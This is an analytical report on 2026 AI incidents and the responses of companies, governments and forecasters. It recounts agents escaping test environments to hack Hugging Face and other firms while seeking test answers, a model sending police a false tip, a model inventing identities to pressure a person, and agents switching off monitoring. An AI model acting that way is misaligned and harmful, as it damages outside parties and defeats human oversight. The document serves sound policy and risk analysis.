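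In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues report that skeptics cited self-driving cars as evidence that the last few tasks in a job take a long time to automate. The cars are also an example of how regulators treat a visible failure. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. The state could act that fast because Cruise already needed a permit. Congress would have had to write a new law, and by 2025 it had still not passed a comprehensive one on self-driving cars.

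In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody fell ill, but by October the government had paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza and some coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced case-by-case review. After COVID-19, a comparable step came only in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind. Soares was right in 2022 that little had been done about risky virus research, but if he expected that to continue, he was mistaken.

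A few harmless laboratory accidents in 2014 led to a pause within months, but a pandemic that killed millions took five years to lead to one. One likely reason is that everyone knew what had gone wrong in 2014, whereas scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Another is that the 2014 pause only required agencies to withhold their own money. Institutions seem to react faster when the cause is clear and someone already has the power to act.

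### The AI incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had left an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 agents were allegedly involved. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The company found that the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

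Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists similar cases that other companies then found. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during a hacking exercise with a fictional scenario. Meta reported on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a misconfigured test. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

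Some incidents happened outside hacking tests. An Anthropic model assigned to make up and perform exercises on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police site marked it as spam. Another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, was attacking a simulated network in a test by the UK AI Security Institute when it invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that real people were involved.

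These are warning shots in the sense used here. They support the expectation that AI will have public failures before a fatal one more strongly than the expectation that people will notice in time.

OpenAI's agents had begun probing Hugging Face by May 13, two months before the break-in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found the evidence months later and thinks that catching it in May could have prevented the July attack. In August, OpenAI had disclosed one event from May 13, and it has accepted that it should have reacted sooner to some early signals. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. Google disclosed its three break-ins after *The Wall Street Journal* inquired, and Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long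 to reveal that an agent had entered a government health statistics portal in June.

Under Birkland's definition, policymakers and the public learn of an event at the same time. When an AI system fails, the company usually finds out first, if anyone does, and decides when to tell others. The 1983 missile alarm may therefore be a closer precedent than Chernobyl.

Sources disagree on how many incidents there have been. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times and had made 27 cases public. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* mentions an account that puts the number in the tens of thousands across several companies. The totals presumably count different things, from serious break-ins to agents ignoring minor instructions. A forecaster's view of how common warnings are will therefore depend heavily on which total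 they use.

The incidents are also weak evidence about the systems that most worry Alexander and Yudkowsky. These agents left plenty of traces and seem to have been pursuing a better score on a task rather than power. A system that was patiently hiding its aims would have behaved better. A later finding is closer to what they fear. According to the complaint described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

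### What the companies did

In August OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". In response, it paused part of its training for two weeks and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

The response to the earlier failure did not prevent a repeat. California's complaint describes an agent that escaped during a training run on September 20 and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

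Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models the day after it disclosed its agents' contact with US government websites. On September 28 it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. Anthropic wrote in August that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

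A company that pauses loses time to its competitors, so a pause is better evidence of concern than a promise. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is especially relevant to the proposed explanation because the model had not harmed the public. OpenAI acted on what its own staff had seen. In the earlier formula, this counts partly as action without a warning, although the summer's incidents had surely made the company more cautious.

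The same companies have also loosened their commitments. In February 2026, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it did so to avoid slowing down. Anthropic's later pause shows that a company can still stop when it chooses to, but the dropped pledge is better evidence of whether it will stop when stopping is very expensive.

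Many employees seem to doubt that their companies can manage this alone. According to Babel's *A fear of AI has overshadowed wars in the US*, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" after the July attack. It asked the US government to join an international effort to set limits on the autonomous development of AI.

*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within a week of OpenAI's announcement, many large technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, had signed an open letter against a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign. Dozens of companies also formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defense. Safety advocates had drawn the opposite lesson, because they expected open models to match the attackers' abilities within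 months and because users can sometimes remove the safeguards from such models.

This looks a lot like Three Mile Island, where both sides were ready, the visible damage was small, and each side used the event to argue for what it already wanted. That should worry anyone whose low estimate of catastrophe risk assumes that a frightening failure will push everyone in the same direction.

### What governments did

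The clearest reactions to the attack came from American states. Dempsey reports that the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI on August 3 to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, and that Alabama issued a subpoena on August 20. California announced an investigation in early September and sued on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI's announcement. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand answers.

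California sued OpenAI under existing law, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state wants a court to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each of the two named defendants $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted as one violation, the fines would be only $200,000 per defendant. The court order would matter far more, because it would force OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure test environments in place (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

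No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has worked openly to understand and fix the problem. Even if California wins, an order against OpenAI would not bind the other laboratories.

Several other measures were under way before the attack, and it would be a mistake to count them as responses to it:

- The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with a timetable that already gave it enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026.
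- At least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm that its chatbot had allegedly done to its users, which is a different failure.
- Dempsey lists the Federal Trade Commission's investigation alongside those that followed the attack, but Axios reported in September that it had started before OpenAI disclosed what had happened.

Laws that predate a failure can help afterwards, as Cruise's permits did. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

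The federal executive has mostly relied on voluntary measures. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. Days earlier, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents. Both agreements came after the summer's failures and amid public alarm, but neither names a particular incident as its cause, and the talks between the two governments also served other purposes. Trump has refused to slow AI down and, Babel reports, is confident that a smart president will be enough protection.

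The channel with China resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which also cost little and required neither side to give up any weapons. It could be useful in a crisis, but it would not stop either country from building something dangerous.

Dempsey suspects that much of this activity may be "churn" but thinks some of it could have real force. The record so far fits that description. Authorities that already had a legal tool used it within weeks or months, while bodies that needed to write new binding rules had not finished by mid-November, which is roughly what one would expect from the histories of robotaxis and virus research. People with high estimates of catastrophe can accept that institutions react but doubt that they will get past letters, lawsuits and pledges before the systems become too capable to stop.

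### The 2023 questions for 2030

The 2023 study gives a fixed standard for judging these events because its participants made their forecasts about warnings and policy well before 2026. Most of its questions run until 2030, so thresholds not yet met could still be met.

The incidents of 2026 came nowhere near the damage thresholds in the study's questions about warning shots, and by all accounts they killed nobody. Rosenberg and colleagues defined a "warning shot" as an AI system causing more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. A separate question about escalating warning shots requires two disasters within three years. The first must kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage, and the second at least 100,000 people or $10 billion. A fall in a company's market value doesn't count as damage, and a panel must largely agree that the disaster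 would not have happened without recent AI.

So these questions could all resolve as "no" even though the world has had the kind of event that both OpenAI and its critics call a warning. Someone who looked only at the resolved questions in 2030 might conclude that there had been no warning.

The US government has also not required tests of AI systems before deployment, which was another of the study's questions. A voluntary accord doesn't meet that condition, and neither would a court order in California. The answer may not matter much to the dispute, since learning it would not have changed the median participant's risk estimate in either camp. Another question was whether there will be an enforced international agreement to pause AI development for at least six months. That condition is unmet too, since OpenAI's pauses were its own decision and bound nobody else. The answer would leave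 the median skeptic's estimate unchanged, but the median concerned participant expected to learn a little from it.

The study also asked about a set of policy proposals, and that question is harder to judge. It uses the list in Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. The table gives one interpretation of where each idea stood in mid-November 2026.

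| Muehlhauser's idea | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control exports of frontier models | Arguable | The government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June, but this was not a general rule |
| Require security features on advanced chips | Open | No general requirement |
| Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Open | No licensing system |
| License the development of frontier models | Open | No licensing system |
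| Require strong information security | Open | Voluntary commitments only |
| Require safety tests, some by an independent auditor | Open | The White House accord is voluntary |
| Fund alignment and interpretability research | Arguable | Federal agencies fund some, but he wanted carefully specified kinds |
| Fund defensive security research | Probably met | He thought even very broad funding would help |
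| Protect safety collaboration from antitrust law | Open | No safe harbor |
| Require incident reports | Arguable | California has required some since January 2026, but there is no general federal duty |
| Clarify developers' liability | Open | California's suit may eventually help |
| Create ways to shut down large clusters quickly | Open | No general requirement |

The study included two versions of a question about this list. The short version requires four of the twelve ideas to be implemented and doesn't specify by whom. A generous judge who accepted California's reporting law and every other arguable case would count exactly four. The longer version requires five, all implemented by the federal government, and even that judge would count only three. The same events could therefore count as a success for institutions under one wording and a failure under the other.

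Of Muehlhauser's ideas, the September 20 escape most directly supports the last one. He noted that most data centers, as far as he knew, had no power switch that works without a network connection. A run that continues for two hours after someone detects a problem would be a good reason to install one. Nobody seems to have made a rule in response to the event, as Birkland would predict for a proposal without an organized group behind it.

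A further question, about power-seeking, is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows any of several behaviors, including autonomous hacking and evading its developers' attempts to restrict it. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance and the skeptics 5%.

Much of the AI shutdown that people imagined in 2023 has arguably happened. OpenAI's agents hacked another company without instructions to do so, and OpenAI shut them down. The models behind them very probably cost more than $10 million to develop. But stopping a group of running agents isn't clearly the same as disabling the model they run on, and delaying a release leaves a model intact. The hacking by Anthropic's models is an even less clear case, because they had instructions to break into something as part of an exercise and reached the wrong targets. A strict judge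 would probably say the event hasn't happened, because people in 2023 were surely thinking of a developer shutting down a whole system.

This question ranked fourth of 37 in how much the median skeptic expected to learn from the answer, although 11 people are too few for a reliable ranking. The skeptics' own forecasts imply that they should change their estimates if a panel decides that the event has happened. But they might feel that a much milder event than they had in mind had met the wording. Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated that someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely would assume a "yes" came from a harmless case, while someone who expects danger would imagine a frightening one.

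### How people read the events

Perrigo reports that safety advocates saw the July attack as the kind of event they had long predicted and a sign of worse to come. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the probing in May a "clear warning sign" that could have helped prevent the attack.

Critics of the industry tended to blame poor security. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack the predictable result of putting growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta has given no estimate of catastrophe himself. His account could support a low estimate, because careless companies are a familiar problem with familiar remedies, or a high one, because the same companies may also be careless with a far more dangerous system.

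In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios counted more than 110 million views of his post. Hubinger publicly agreed with him and added that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

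None of these statements shows that an estimate has changed. Hubinger gave no earlier figure to compare with his estimate of more than 10%. Christiano's warning is conditional and includes no number, so it can't be compared with his 22% from 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, gives 10% to 20% but calls all such figures a "wild guess", according to Axios. Yann LeCun, a skeptic, still considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The large surveys by AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute can't show a change either, because both had collected their answers before OpenAI's announcement.

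The 2023 study was designed with this kind of evidence in mind. One of its still-open questions is whether the median superforecaster will put the risk at 5% or more when surveyed again in 2030. Another is whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Shah and Soares, will have halved their estimates by then.

The best evidence that institutional reactions change estimates comes from the study itself, in the spring of 2023. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Those three went from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20%, and from 21% to 18%. The last had not really included regulation in the original estimate.

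These changes are in the direction the proposed explanation predicts, and they happened without a disaster, but they are small compared with the gap. The participant who halved their estimate to 30% was still at 250 times the median skeptic's estimate. The hopes behind the changes were also only partly fulfilled. The participant who moved to 18% expected at least the European Union and the United States to adopt regulation that would meaningfully reduce the risk. The European Union passed its AI Act, but American federal policy has gone back and forth, so a consistent forecaster might by now have reversed part of the change.

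One skeptical participant saw a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would justify a new estimate, and was almost certain that the new one would be higher. The participant concluded that the current estimate must be too low and multiplied it by ten.

The incidents of 2026 might leave many estimates of catastrophe unchanged because they could raise both the perceived danger and confidence that it will be corrected. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI that would be catastrophic if uncorrected at 20%, and the chance that correction works at 50%, for a total risk of 10%. After the summer's failures, she thinks dangerous behavior is more likely and raises the first figure to 25%. The lawsuits and pauses encourage her, and she raises the second to 60%. Her total is still 10%, so a survey of overall estimates would record no change even though she revised both figures.
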